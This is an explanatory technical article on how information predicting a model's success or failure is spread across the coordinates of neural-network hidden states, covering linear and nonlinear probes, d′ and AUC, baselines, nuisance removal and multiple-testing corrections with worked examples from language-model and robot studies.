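# How outcome information is spread across the dimensions of a learned representation, and how to measure it

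## Representations, coordinates and outcomes

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers that stands for the input. Machine-learning researchers call this list a representation; "hidden state" and "activation vector" usually mean the same thing. Researchers can often use the list to predict outcomes, such as whether an answer will be correct, a robot will finish its task, or a program will pass its tests. The information that predicts an outcome could be in one number, in a few, or in a pattern across thousands.

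In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) gave problems from the MATH benchmark to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model specialised in mathematics. They recorded the model's representation, a list of several thousand numbers, after it had processed each problem but before it began to answer. They then trained a simple predictor on these representations to separate the problems the model went on to solve from those it failed. For a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one failed problem, the predictor gives the solved one the higher score 82.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The outcome can therefore be partly predicted from the representation before the model answers. Simple features of the problem text also predict it to some extent. On the same measure, a predictor using only weighted word counts reaches 76.0%, and one using only the problem's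 length reaches 70%.

A score of 82.7% doesn't show where in the list that information is. The score could equally come from one highly informative number among thousands or from every number being slightly informative.

### Coordinates, directions and subspaces

A representation is a list of d numbers, h = (h₁, h₂, …, h_d). A coordinate is one entry in the list, such as h₇. Papers also call it a dimension, an axis or a neuron. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), for example, defines a neuron as an individual coordinate of the hidden state. Other papers use "neuron" only for units in the intermediate computation inside a layer, so neuron counts from different papers are not always comparable.

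A direction is a weighted sum of coordinates: s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d. With h = (3, −1, 2) and weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), the sum is 1.8 − 0.8 + 0 = 1. Most directions mix many coordinates, but a single coordinate is also a direction, with only one non-zero weight. In the lecture notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) writes a single coordinate as the vector with a 1 in one position and 0 in all the others.

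A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, and its rank is the number of those directions that are independent. For lists of three numbers, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a plane of rank 2. Adding (1, 1, 0) leaves the rank at 2 because that direction is the sum of the other two.

Bau contrasts two views of how networks arrange information. On the local hypothesis, individual neurons correspond to interpretable variables. On the distributed view, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart defended in the 1980s, every neuron helps encode many concepts. Some neurons seem to track one recognisable thing, but many others have no clear meaning on their own, so it isn't safe to assume either arrangement for outcome information.

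### Three kinds of outcome

An outcome label is a result that becomes known after researchers record the representation, or that someone judges from outside. Researchers pair language model representations with at least three different kinds of outcome label, and the findings for each kind are easy to mix up.

One outcome is the model's own future success. The researcher records the model's state at the end of the question, lets the model answer, and marks the answer right or wrong. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) did this with trivia questions in *No Answer Needed*. Di Cicco (2026) did it with programming tasks in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. In that paper, the representation is a list of 2,560 numbers at the last position of the prompt, and the label is whether the code the model then writes passes its unit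 tests.

Labeling an outcome a "success" requires a rule. Lugoloobi and colleagues use several: whether a single deterministic answer is right, whether the most frequent of K sampled answers is right, whether at least one of K is right, and the success rate, which is the share of sampled answers that are right. The label depends on the rule, so a problem that a model solves on 30% of tries is a failure on most single tries but counts as a success 83% of the time if only one of five tries has to be right.

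Other studies label the correctness of an answer that the model is shown. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, feed the model a question followed by a candidate answer and record the state at the final position. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking the incorrect one from the model's own outputs where possible. Because every question appears once with each label, its difficulty cannot predict the label. A predictor of future success, applied before an answer exists, could easily pick up on difficulty. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) gets a similar benefit by comparing the model's own passing and failing attempts at the same problem.

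The comparison class matters as much as the label. Armstrong and colleagues computed one direction by comparing correct answers with no answer, and another by comparing correct answers with incorrect ones. The first direction was more consistent across questions, but it mostly reflected whether any answer was present. When used to choose answers on a four-option science test with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, it was right 27.6% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The second direction was right 66.5% of the time.

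The remaining kind of label is value, a term from reinforcement learning for the reward an agent can expect from its current position. Xu and colleagues define it for a partly written solution as V(sₜ) = E[r(s_T) | sₜ], where sₜ is the text so far, s_T is the finished text, and r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Value is therefore the probability of a correct final answer, which rises after a good step and falls after an error. Before the first step, it equals the success rate. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also uses states from partway through reasoning on maths problems, as well as the state before any answer.

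Even when correctness labels are accurate, a predictor trained on them may be detecting the model's own judgement of the answer, because that judgement usually agrees with objective correctness (Lu, 2026, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*). Lu built cases in which the two conflict and tested four models of up to 14 billion parameters. The direction associated with self-judgement transferred between mathematical reasoning and factual recall at better than chance, but the direction associated with correctness did not. "Correctness information" is therefore best understood as whatever in the representation predicts the correctness label.

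### Probes

A probe is a small predictor trained to predict a label from a frozen representation, so the network does not change while the probe trains. The common form, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and predicts success when the sum is high. Researchers test it on examples it was not trained on. Di Cicco gives the usual interpretation, that the probe's performance measures how linearly decodable the property is.

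There are two standard ways to choose the weights. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues average the representations of all correctly answered questions, average those of all incorrectly answered ones, and subtract: w = μ_true − μ_false. To score a new representation h they subtract the midpoint μ of the two averages and measure how far the remainder extends along w:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

This method needs no optimisation. The alternative, logistic regression, adjusts the weights to fit the labels and can give less weight to coordinates that are merely noisy. Lugoloobi and colleagues use it for success-or-failure labels, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

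A linear probe reads exactly one direction, however many of its weights are non-zero. Its success therefore shows that one useful direction exists, but not whether there are others or how many coordinates the useful one needs. A non-linear probe, such as the small two-layer network that Xu and colleagues use, can combine several directions in ways that no weighted sum can reproduce.

### Measuring separation: d′ and AUC

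Comparing a coordinate with a direction, or one direction with another, takes a common scale. Take any single number computed from the representation (a coordinate or a probe's score) and collect its values separately for successes and for failures. The mean shift, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of the spread within a class. In the form that Das and Geisler (2021), in *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions*, give for two classes with the same standard deviation σ:

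d′ = |μ₁ − μ₀| / σ

If successes average 5 on a coordinate, failures average 4, and values within each class have a standard deviation of 2, then d′ is 0.5.

The other measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. The 82.7% for the maths problems is an AUC of 0.827. The curve plots the share of successes above a threshold against the share of failures above it, as the threshold moves across all values. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* shows that the area under this curve equals the random-pair probability. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. A predictor also can't raise its AUC by always predicting the more common class. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 80.9% of the MATH problems in the single-answer setting, so a predictor that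 labelled every problem "solved" would be right 80.9% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5.

When both classes follow a normal distribution with equal spread, each measure determines the other. Draw one value from the successes and one from the failures. Their difference is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². The success scores higher whenever the difference is positive, and the probability of that is

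AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the function that gives the share of a standard normal curve lying below a point. Here d′ has a sign, positive when successes have the higher mean.

| d′ | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.983 |

Inverting the formula converts the maths probe's AUC of 0.827 into a d′ of about 1.33. This conversion is reliable only if the formula's assumptions hold, including that both classes have equal spread. For classes of unequal spread, *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives AUC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), where one class has mean 0 and spread 1 and the other has mean μ and spread σ. Setting σ to 1 recovers the simpler formula. With μ fixed at 2, raising σ from 1 to 2 lowers the AUC from 0.921 to 0.814.

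### Two representations with the same information

Two hypothetical networks each have a representation with 100 coordinates. Within each class (successes and failures), every coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the others. The networks differ only in how the coordinates' averages change between the two classes.

In representation A, one coordinate averages 2 higher for successes than for failures, and the other 99 have the same average in both classes. In representation B, every coordinate averages 0.2 higher for successes.

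| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates that carry a shift | 1 | 100 |
| Size of the shift in each | 2 | 0.2 |
| AUC of the best single coordinate | 0.921 | 0.556 |
| AUC of the best probe on all 100 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

Each coordinate of B reveals very little about the outcome on its own. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the best threshold on any one coordinate classifies 54% of cases correctly, compared with 84% for the informative coordinate in A. Shifts this small also occur in real recordings. *Dissociation of Attentional State and Behavioral Outcome Using Local Field Potentials* compared electrical signals from the brain between hits and misses, and between attention and inattention, and reported a largest d′ of about 0.3.

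Together, the 100 coordinates of B separate the classes much better than any one of them does. Summing them gives class averages that differ by 100 × 0.2 = 20. The noise grows more slowly because independent variations partly cancel. The sum has a variance of 100, and so a standard deviation of 10. Its d′ is therefore 20/10 = 2 and its AUC is 0.921, the same as for A's one informative coordinate. Summing the coordinates of A gives a d′ of only 0.2, because the class averages differ by 2 and the standard deviation is again 10. The best weights for A use only the one informative coordinate and the best weights for B are equal, but the total information is the same because B is a rotated copy of A.

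These figures are upper limits for a probe with ideal weights. A probe that estimates 100 weights from a limited sample will perform worse. Also, the noise in different coordinates is rarely independent in real networks.

### Coordinates, directions and use

A and B pull apart three questions that papers on "where the information is" often run together.

A predictor needs only one coordinate for A, but for B it loses a little accuracy with each coordinate it leaves out.

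A single direction carries the outcome information in both A and B, so B can correctly be called both "distributed" and "one-dimensional". Real outcomes may need more than one direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a direction on trivia questions. It had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.83 on new trivia questions, but only between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. This is consistent with a separate direction for arithmetic.

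A probe can't show which coordinates or directions the network uses, because it can read a number that no later layer uses. Finding out takes an intervention, such as Xu and colleagues' experiment, which set chosen coordinates to zero and measured how many problems the model still solved. The question can't be answered for A and B, because a description of averages and spreads leaves out everything the later layers compute from them.

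## How much outcome information the whole representation holds

Representations A and B each had a d′ of 2 by construction. For a real network, researchers have to estimate the total before they can say how the information is spread. Suppose one coordinate, read alone, has an AUC of 0.60. It holds nearly all the readable information if a probe on the full list of coordinates reaches 0.61, but only a small part if that probe reaches 0.92. If question length also gives an AUC of 0.60, the coordinate may only be tracking length.

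The full-vector score has to come from held-out cases, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training data. Di Cicco had 444 programming tasks and 2,560 coordinates, so training on 80% of the tasks gives about 355 points in 2,560 dimensions. With fewer points than dimensions, some weighted sum will almost always separate the points perfectly, even if their labels are random, so a perfect training score doesn't show that the representation holds outcome information.

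### Fitting the probe

The researcher freezes the model and records one vector per case from a chosen layer and position in the text. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried every layer and several positions at the end of the prompt. Di Cicco used only the last position, in the top eight of the model's 36 layers.

Related examples, such as several attempts at one problem or many moments from one robot run, have to stay together in either the training or the test data. A random split puts near-duplicates on both sides, and a probe can then score well by identifying the problem or the run. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* therefore keeps all attempts at a problem in the same fold. Di Cicco avoided the issue by using one attempt per task.

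Di Cicco's fitting procedure is typical. It rescales every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then keeps the principal components (the directions along which the representations vary most) that together account for 95% of the variance. It then fits a logistic regression to those components, with a penalty on large weights. Every step uses only the training tasks. The component step ignores the labels, so it can discard a direction that varies little but predicts the outcome well. This is one reason to treat a full-vector score as a lower limit on the outcome information the representation holds.

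Choosing the best of eight layers by test score also biases that score upward, because the top layer wins partly by luck. Di Cicco used nested cross-validation to avoid this. In each of 50 random splits, cross-validation on the training tasks determined the layer and the penalty, and the test tasks were used only once, for the final score. This procedure selected layer 30 in 16 splits and layer 29 in 13, so no single layer stood out. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* reports the highest AUC over all layers without a further holdout, so its peak figures are probably biased upward.

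Small datasets make this worse. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, with 1,500 validation and 5,000 test problems, the probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues selected scored 0.891 on validation and 0.846 on test. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition with 149 validation and 30 test problems, the selected probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.679.

### What the full probe has to beat

The most basic check is to shuffle the labels and train again. If the score doesn't fall to chance, something has leaked between training and test. A probe that relies on a nuisance variable can still pass this check, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the nuisance. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a probe that separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, and 5,000 shuffles showed that this was far beyond chance. Differences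 in task format explained all of the result. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a probe for valid reasoning also passed the shuffling check, but it scored at chance or below on a held-out group of cases.

A probe therefore also has to beat predictors that don't use the representation. The table gives AUCs for outcomes that the probe predicted before the model answered.

| Outcome | Full-vector probe | Best simple baseline |
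|---|---|---|
| Trivia answers, six models (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 (question embedding) |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | 0.827 | 0.760 (word counts) |
| GSM8K, same model (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | 0.778 | 0.62 (length) |
| Code, Qwen3-4B (Di Cicco) | 0.881 | 0.657 (prompt length) |

The code probe has the widest margin over its baseline, but that baseline is a single number per task. The trivia probe was compared with a much stronger one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues took six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, used 10,000 trivia questions to choose the layer, and tested on others. For the baseline, they fed each question to a separate OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into 3,072 numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers. This classifier predicted success better than the probe on the model's own state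 for five of the six models. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, where the probe scored 0.826 and the baseline 0.759.

That comparison somewhat favors the embedding baseline, which had fitted weights, whereas the probe was only a difference between two averages. The probe also did better than the baseline on most of the other factual datasets, without retraining. On questions about which country a city is in, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's direction scored 0.880 and the baseline 0.672. So the hidden state does seem to hold something that the question's general meaning doesn't. Finding the direction also takes relatively little data, since about 2,560 training questions gave the same performance as 48,540.

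*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) checks whether a probe detects more than question difficulty by including a baseline that is given each question's category. The categories have correctness rates of 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%. Compared with the paper's strongest prompt baseline, the hidden state added 2.4 percentage points of accuracy over all questions but did 2.5 points worse within one category. Both differences are smaller than the variation between folds, though the same probe could have seemed successful without the category baseline.

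Lugoloobi and colleagues used a better measure of difficulty, estimated from students' performance on problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition. Their probe for the model's own success predicted majority-vote results better than that measure did at all three reasoning settings of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, so at least some of the information the probe used was specific to the model.

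*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests this more directly by checking whether a different model's hidden state predicts a model's correctness as well as its own does. The model's own representation had no advantage on MATH or GSM1K, even on problems where the models disagreed. On factual questions, the advantage was small or absent over the full test sets but appeared in all nine configurations when the comparison covered only the disagreements. Much of the "correctness information" in a mathematics representation may therefore be information about the problem, which any competent reader would have.

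Once the model has started writing, the baseline has to include what it has written. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reads the hidden states after a fixed number of generated tokens. Among 412 responses that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens, the hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. Only 45 of the 412 responses were incorrect, which weakens this comparison. A fine-tuned language model reading the visible text also predicted correctness better than the token probabilities did, and across questions the hidden states did not beat every such model. The hidden states did still carry some signal when comparing two answers to the same question.

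In one pooled evaluation in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a crude rule based on length outscored two probes in all 20 runs.

### Removing a nuisance variable

Beating a baseline shows that the probe reads more than the baseline does, but not how much of the probe's score depends on the same information. Residualising addresses this. For a nuisance variable z, such as prompt length, the researcher fits a straight line for each coordinate on the training cases:

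hⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼz + eⱼ

The fitted part, aⱼ + bⱼz, is the value of coordinate j predicted from length. The researcher subtracts it from both the training and test cases and trains the probe on the remainders eⱼ. If a coordinate rises by 0.01 for each extra token, a prompt 200 tokens longer than average has 2 more subtracted from that coordinate than a prompt of average length. The researcher must fit the lines on the training cases alone, and refit them for each new split, so that the test cases don't influence the features.

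Di Cicco removed length this way from all 2,560 coordinates, and the probe's AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.842. Length alone gives an AUC of 0.657, which is 0.157 above chance, yet removing it lowered the probe's AUC by only 0.039. AUC differences don't add up, so the difference between these figures is not length's share.

Residualising removes only the linear effect of prompt length. If a coordinate depends on the square of the length, some of that dependence survives. Di Cicco gives indirect evidence that this matters little. A random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network, each given only the length, did no better than 0.657. Removing only length is a more serious gap, because the tasks came from three difficulty tiers and the probe may still be detecting the tier.

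Long prompts may fail more often because they describe harder tasks. If so, subtracting the effect of length also removes real information about difficulty. The residualised score then understates how much outcome information the representation holds, and the raw score overstates it, so it makes sense to report both.

When a model makes several attempts at each problem, comparing those attempts with each other is cleaner. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* centres the representations within each problem and counts how often a passing attempt scores higher than a failing attempt at the same problem. This removes the effect of anything constant for the problem, such as its length or difficulty, even if that effect is nonlinear. The method can't be used on representations taken before generation, because they are identical for every attempt at a problem.

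Confidence is harder to classify as a nuisance. A model's output probabilities come from its hidden states, so a probe that detects confidence is detecting something real, though it may be nothing an observer couldn't get from the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much outcome information remains after controlling for confidence. The outcome is loss, meaning how badly the model predicts each next token, so the results don't carry over directly to whole answers. Carmichael regressed the loss on the highest output probability and the length of the activation vector, then trained a probe to predict whether each token's loss was above or below the regression's estimate.

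For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the rank correlation between a raw probe and the loss was 0.514. The controls reduced it to 0.289, and adding the entropy of the output distribution as a further control reduced it to 0.211. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%), so more than half of it came from information available at the output. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored near zero, so the remaining correlation isn't just noise.

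### Success and failure in robots

Robot studies report some of the highest full-vector scores, but the highest deserves the least weight. In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model, a network that predicts a compressed description of what a robot's camera will show next. They then tested whether a linear probe on the predicted descriptions could distinguish failing runs from successful ones.

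On stacking three blocks in the RoboTwin simulator, the probe reached an AUC of 0.993 for short windows of a run and 1.000 after averaging over each run. There were 22 successful runs and 20 failures. Windows from the same run are not independent, so the evidence amounts to 42 cases. One more failing run that ranked below every success would have lowered the run-level AUC to about 0.95. The counts are also uncertain, because the same passage refers to 17 failing and 92 successful trajectories.

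Windows from the first part of a run also gave a suspiciously high score, 0.997, before most errors would have had time to happen. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a failure signature present from the start, but the successful and failed runs could also have differed in some other way from the start. In the training data, failures came from perturbed scenes and half-trained policies. If the test failures did too, a probe could score well by detecting the scene or the policy, and splitting the data by run would not prevent this.

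Their larger test is more believable. It uses 109 failing and 100 successful runs from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with 16 windows from each run. They standardised the predictions within each task so that the probe couldn't gain from identifying the task, reduced them to 64 components, and kept all windows from a run in the same fold. The AUC was 0.79 for single windows and 0.87 for whole runs. It rose from 0.60 for early windows to 0.82 for middle ones and 0.85 for those near the failure, as expected if the probe is detecting a developing error.

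Outcome labels had shaped this representation, though, because the second stage of training pushes matched successes and failures apart. After the first stage, which trains on failed runs but doesn't contrast them with successes, the figures were 0.74 and 0.81.

*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, about 30,500 labelled runs. The classes were split 1:2, so always guessing the larger one would be right about 67% of the time. Classifiers trained on the outputs of six frozen image encoders were 83.5% to 90.6% accurate. Their input covered the whole video, including its end, so they were recognising the outcome rather than forecasting it. Accuracy dropped when a world model generated the representations, for instance from 90.5% to 78.9% with V-JEPA 2.1.

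### When a nonlinear probe does better

Most measures of how information is spread, including a coordinate's mean shift and a linear probe's weights, detect only information that a weighted sum of coordinates can recover, so they can miss outcome information completely. Suppose two independent coordinates are each symmetric around zero, and a case is a success whenever they have the same sign. Each coordinate alone has the same distribution for successes and failures, so its d′ is 0. Every weighted sum of the two has an AUC of 0.5, so a linear analysis would find no outcome information. But their product is positive for every success and negative for every failure, so a probe that can multiply them reaches an AUC of 1.

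A researcher can test for this by training a small neural network on the same vectors and the same split. If the network beats the linear probe, linear measures capture only part of the outcome information. Lugoloobi and colleagues appear to have found such a case in GPT-OSS-20B set to reason at length, where the linear probe's AUC was 0.64 and the nonlinear probe's was 0.76. Under the equal-spread formula, these correspond to d′ values of about 0.5 and 1, so the linear probe would miss about half of the separation. They suggest that long reasoning preserves the signal but in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

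Both figures are averages over three test sets, and the separate results don't support that reading:

| Test set | Problems | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The linear probe is ahead on both large sets, and the nonlinear probe's whole advantage comes from the 30 AIME problems. The model solved 28 of those (93.3%) and failed two. The AIME AUC is therefore computed from only 56 pairs of one solved and one failed problem, and moving one failure from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes it by 0.5. The nonlinear probe did much worse at the same reasoning setting when measured by rank correlation with the model's success rate on AMC problems, scoring 0.11 against the linear probe's 0.40.

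There is better evidence that long reasoning makes success harder to predict from the prompt. On 2,975 AMC problems, the linear AUC fell from 0.793 at the low reasoning setting to 0.691 at the high one. But on MATH it hardly changed, going from 0.848 to 0.855.

A nonlinear probe can also score lower than a linear one for reasons unrelated to the representation. Lugoloobi and colleagues' nonlinear probe has a hidden layer of 256 units, which gives it roughly 256 times as many weights as their linear probe. On code from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with 458 training problems, it scored 0.56 and the linear probe scored 0.91. Such a network can approximate any weighted sum, so its lower score reflects poor fitting, not missing information.

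The extra flexibility can also lead to overestimates of how much information the representation holds, so a nonlinear gain needs its own control. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained a two-layer network to read the answer to simple word tasks from hidden states. On a task about the colours of objects, the right answer was among the network's top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, across six models. The figure was 88% to 99% on a control task with arbitrary labels, without which the colour result would have looked like successful decoding.

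For questions about spread, the fair linear baseline for a small network is a trained linear probe. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" as the accuracy of a small network minus linear accuracy, and treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But it measures linear accuracy with the model's own output layer, with no weights trained for the purpose. Information along a direction that the output layer doesn't use would therefore widen the gap even if a trained linear probe could decode it perfectly.

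The larger tests of answer correctness show little difference between linear and nonlinear probes. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote answers on MATH, the linear probe scored 0.845 and the nonlinear one 0.846. *Masked by Consensus* also reached the same main findings with both kinds of probe. Linear measures of spread therefore seem safe to use for these outcomes, although a larger probe trained on more data might reveal information that they miss.

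## Correlating each dimension with the outcome

The simplest way to find which coordinates of a representation carry outcome information is to score each one separately against the outcome label. This needs no training, but it produces thousands of scores, and the largest will look impressive even if no coordinate is informative. Standard significance tests can also miss most of a signal that is spread across many weak coordinates.

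### Scores for a single coordinate

The usual score is the correlation between a coordinate's value and the label, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. Statisticians call this the point-biserial correlation. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to a two-valued variable, and He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, write it as

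r = ((x̄₁ − x̄₀) / s) · √(n₁n₀ / n²)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the coordinate's averages over the n₁ successes and n₀ failures, n is the total number of cases, and s is the coordinate's standard deviation over all n cases.

Because s covers all the cases, it includes the gap between the classes as well as the spread within each. To connect r with d′, let p be the share of successes and set the standard deviation within each class to 1, so that the two averages differ by d′. The variance over all cases is then 1 + p(1−p)d′², which gives

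r = d′√(p(1−p)) / √(1 + p(1−p)d′²)

With equal numbers of successes and failures, p(1−p) is 1/4 and the formula simplifies to

r = d′ / √(d′² + 4)

For small shifts, r is about half of d′. The informative coordinate in representation A (d′ = 2) has an r of 0.71, and each coordinate in representation B (d′ = 0.2) has an r of 0.10. If 81% of the cases were successes, as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on MATH, each of B's coordinates would have an r of 0.078. Unlike d′ and AUC, r therefore cannot be compared directly across datasets with different success rates.

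A few extreme values can dominate r, but not single-coordinate AUC. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, compute it by ranking all cases on the coordinate and adding up the ranks of the positive cases, R₁:

AUC = (R₁ − n₁(n₁+1)/2) / (n₁n₀)

The subtracted term is the smallest rank sum that n₁ cases can have, so the numerator counts the positive–negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher value. If the two positives among four cases rank second and fourth, R₁ is 6, the numerator is 3, and the AUC is 3/4. Vankadaru and colleagues then take the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, so that a coordinate that is lower in positive cases counts as much as one that is higher. This raises the chance level slightly above 0.5, to about 0.52 on average with 250 cases in each class.

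Both scores can miss a coordinate completely. Suppose its average is 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 for failures and 2 for successes. Values far from zero then point to success, yet r is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. Mutual information does register this. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label, in bits, from knowing the coordinate's value:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

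H(Y) is the uncertainty beforehand, which is 1 bit when successes and failures are equally common.

| Coordinate | r | AUC | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's informative coordinate | 0.71 | 0.921 | 0.49 |
| Any one of B's coordinates | 0.10 | 0.556 | 0.007 |
| Same average, different spread | 0 | 0.500 | 0.13 |

The coordinate whose spread changes holds as much information as one with a mean shift of about 0.9.

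Mutual information is harder to estimate than r because noise can only push the usual estimate up. A common method sorts the values into ten bins and counts successes in each. With 500 cases, the estimate for an uninformative coordinate averages about 0.013 bits, nearly twice the true value for one of B's coordinates. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) avoids this bias by testing whether a nonlinear predictor trained on one coordinate works on unseen cases, and reports that score alongside the squared Pearson correlation and the rank correlation. Such a test would detect a change in spread, but no single-coordinate score can detect information that exists only in a combination of coordinates, such as whether two have the same sign.

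### The largest score by chance

With 500 cases, half of them successes, and 4,096 independent coordinates unrelated to the outcome, the coordinates' correlations with the outcome have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√499, or 0.045. Each coordinate has a 5% chance of an |r| above 0.088, so about 205 of the 4,096 will exceed it.

The typical size of the largest correlation can be calculated directly. If q is the chance that one coordinate's |r| exceeds some level, then the chance that all 4,096 stay below it is (1 − q)^4096. This equals one half when q is about 0.00017, which corresponds to 3.8 standard deviations, or an |r| of 0.17 and an AUC of about 0.60. So the best of these useless coordinates will usually appear to predict the outcome better than any coordinate in B actually does.

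The chance maximum depends much more on the number of cases than on the number of coordinates:

| Cases | Typical largest \|r\|, 100 coordinates | Typical largest \|r\|, 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Di Cicco's coding data has 444 tasks, a 40.1% pass rate and 2,560 coordinates, which is close to the middle row. Scoring each coordinate separately should give a best AUC of about 0.60 by chance alone. Searching all eight recorded layers could raise that to about 0.62, or somewhat less because neighbouring layers are similar.

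In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) measured a chance maximum directly. They tested whether the sign of a coordinate separates a set of 50 related tokens (words or pieces of words) from the rest of a language model's vocabulary. They then drew 100 random sets of 50 tokens and recorded the best coordinate's score for each set. The 95th percentile of these scores was between 0.631 and 0.651 across four models. For the two models with 2,560 coordinates, independence would predict about 0.65. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses a similar control for neurons in protein models, recording the highest AUC that each neuron reaches on randomly chosen tokens.

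### Correcting for many tests

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) describes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 4,096 coordinates, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000012. With 500 cases, a coordinate's correlation with the outcome is then significant only if |r| is at least 0.19. The chance of even one false positive across all the tests is at most 5%. *Truth Neurons* (2025) applies the correction to tests of how much each neuron contributes to correct answers, and *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) applies it to neurons in models of tabular data.

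A researcher who can tolerate some false positives may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the coordinates that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, the threshold for the smallest p-value is the same as under Bonferroni, but the threshold for the tenth smallest rises to about 0.00012. The procedure is therefore most useful when many coordinates are informative. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), on bias in how language models explain success and failure, reports results under both this procedure and Holm's refinement of Bonferroni, and fewer findings remain significant under Holm's.

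Real coordinates are correlated, so 4,096 tests may amount to far fewer independent ones. Bonferroni remains valid but becomes stricter than it needs to be. A permutation test adapts to the correlation:

1. Keep every representation intact and shuffle the outcome labels among the cases.
2. Recompute all 4,096 correlations and record the largest |r|.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima as the threshold.

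Shuffling the outcomes breaks their link with the coordinates but leaves the correlations between coordinates unchanged. If the 4,096 coordinates were 100 groups of exact copies, the correlation threshold from shuffling with 500 cases would be about 0.16, while the Bonferroni threshold would still be 0.19.

How the labels should be shuffled depends on how the data were collected. *How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026), a study of decoding speech from brain recordings, shuffles labels only within each participant and reruns the whole analysis each time. Shuffling across participants would also destroy the differences between them, which could distort the chance level for reasons unrelated to the labels. Similarly, if the data contain several attempts at each problem and the question is what distinguishes a passing attempt from a failing one, the researcher should shuffle labels within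 each problem. When all the windows from a robot run share one outcome, the researcher should instead shuffle the labels of whole runs, because shuffling windows separately would set the threshold too low.

### How a spread signal can look sparse

All 100 coordinates in B are equally informative, each with a true r of 0.10. With 500 cases, the Bonferroni threshold for 100 tests is an |r| of 0.155. The measured correlations scatter around 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.045, so a coordinate passes only if sampling error adds at least 0.055, and about 10 of the 100 do. A researcher who counted the coordinates that passed would wrongly conclude that only one tenth of the representation holds the information.

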